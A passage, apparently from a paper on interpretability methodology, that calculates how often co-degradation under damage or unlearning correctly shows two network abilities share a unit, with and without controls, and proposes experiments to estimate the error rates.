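| Probability that a co-degrading pair shares a unit | 240/520 = 0.46 | 240/310 = 0.77 |

Without controls, co-degradation raises the probability of sharing from 0.30 to 0.46, so the conclusion that the abilities share a unit will be wrong more often than right. With controls, the same conclusion is right about three times in four. Making the test more sensitive helps much less. Even if every sharing pair co-degraded, the probability without controls would be only 300/580, or 0.52.

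Strict controls can also reject real cases. If they reduced the detection rate from 80 to 50 per cent, the probability would be 150/220, or 0.68, which is still much higher than without controls. The result also depends on the starting probability, *s*. For pairs chosen almost at random, *s* might be 0.05, and co-degradation that passed the controls would raise it only to 0.30. In the microprocessor, by contrast, anyone who knows how computers work would be nearly certain beforehand that two games share some transistors, so seeing both fail would barely change the probability.

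With the same numbers and no controls, co-degradation is absent in 60 pairs that share a unit and 420 pairs that don't. Its absence therefore lowers the probability of sharing from 0.30 to 0.125. The 60 sharing pairs may have failed to degrade together because the network had a backup or one ability tolerated more damage.

Applying this calculation to real results requires estimates of *d* and *f*, which none of the studies in this section measured. Researchers could estimate both in the logical-formula networks by erasing clauses without protecting the rest and recording which others failed. Because the weights are readable, the same runs could give separate rates for shared variables and shared neurons. Each unlearning method would need its own estimates, because collateral damage varied widely between methods in the Wikipedia models.

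Error rates from such small networks might not hold for language models. For a closer match, researchers could use gradient masking to train language models on many subjects, with some pairs of subjects sharing reserved weights and others not. They could then apply their usual damage and controls to every pair and count how often the inference is wrong.
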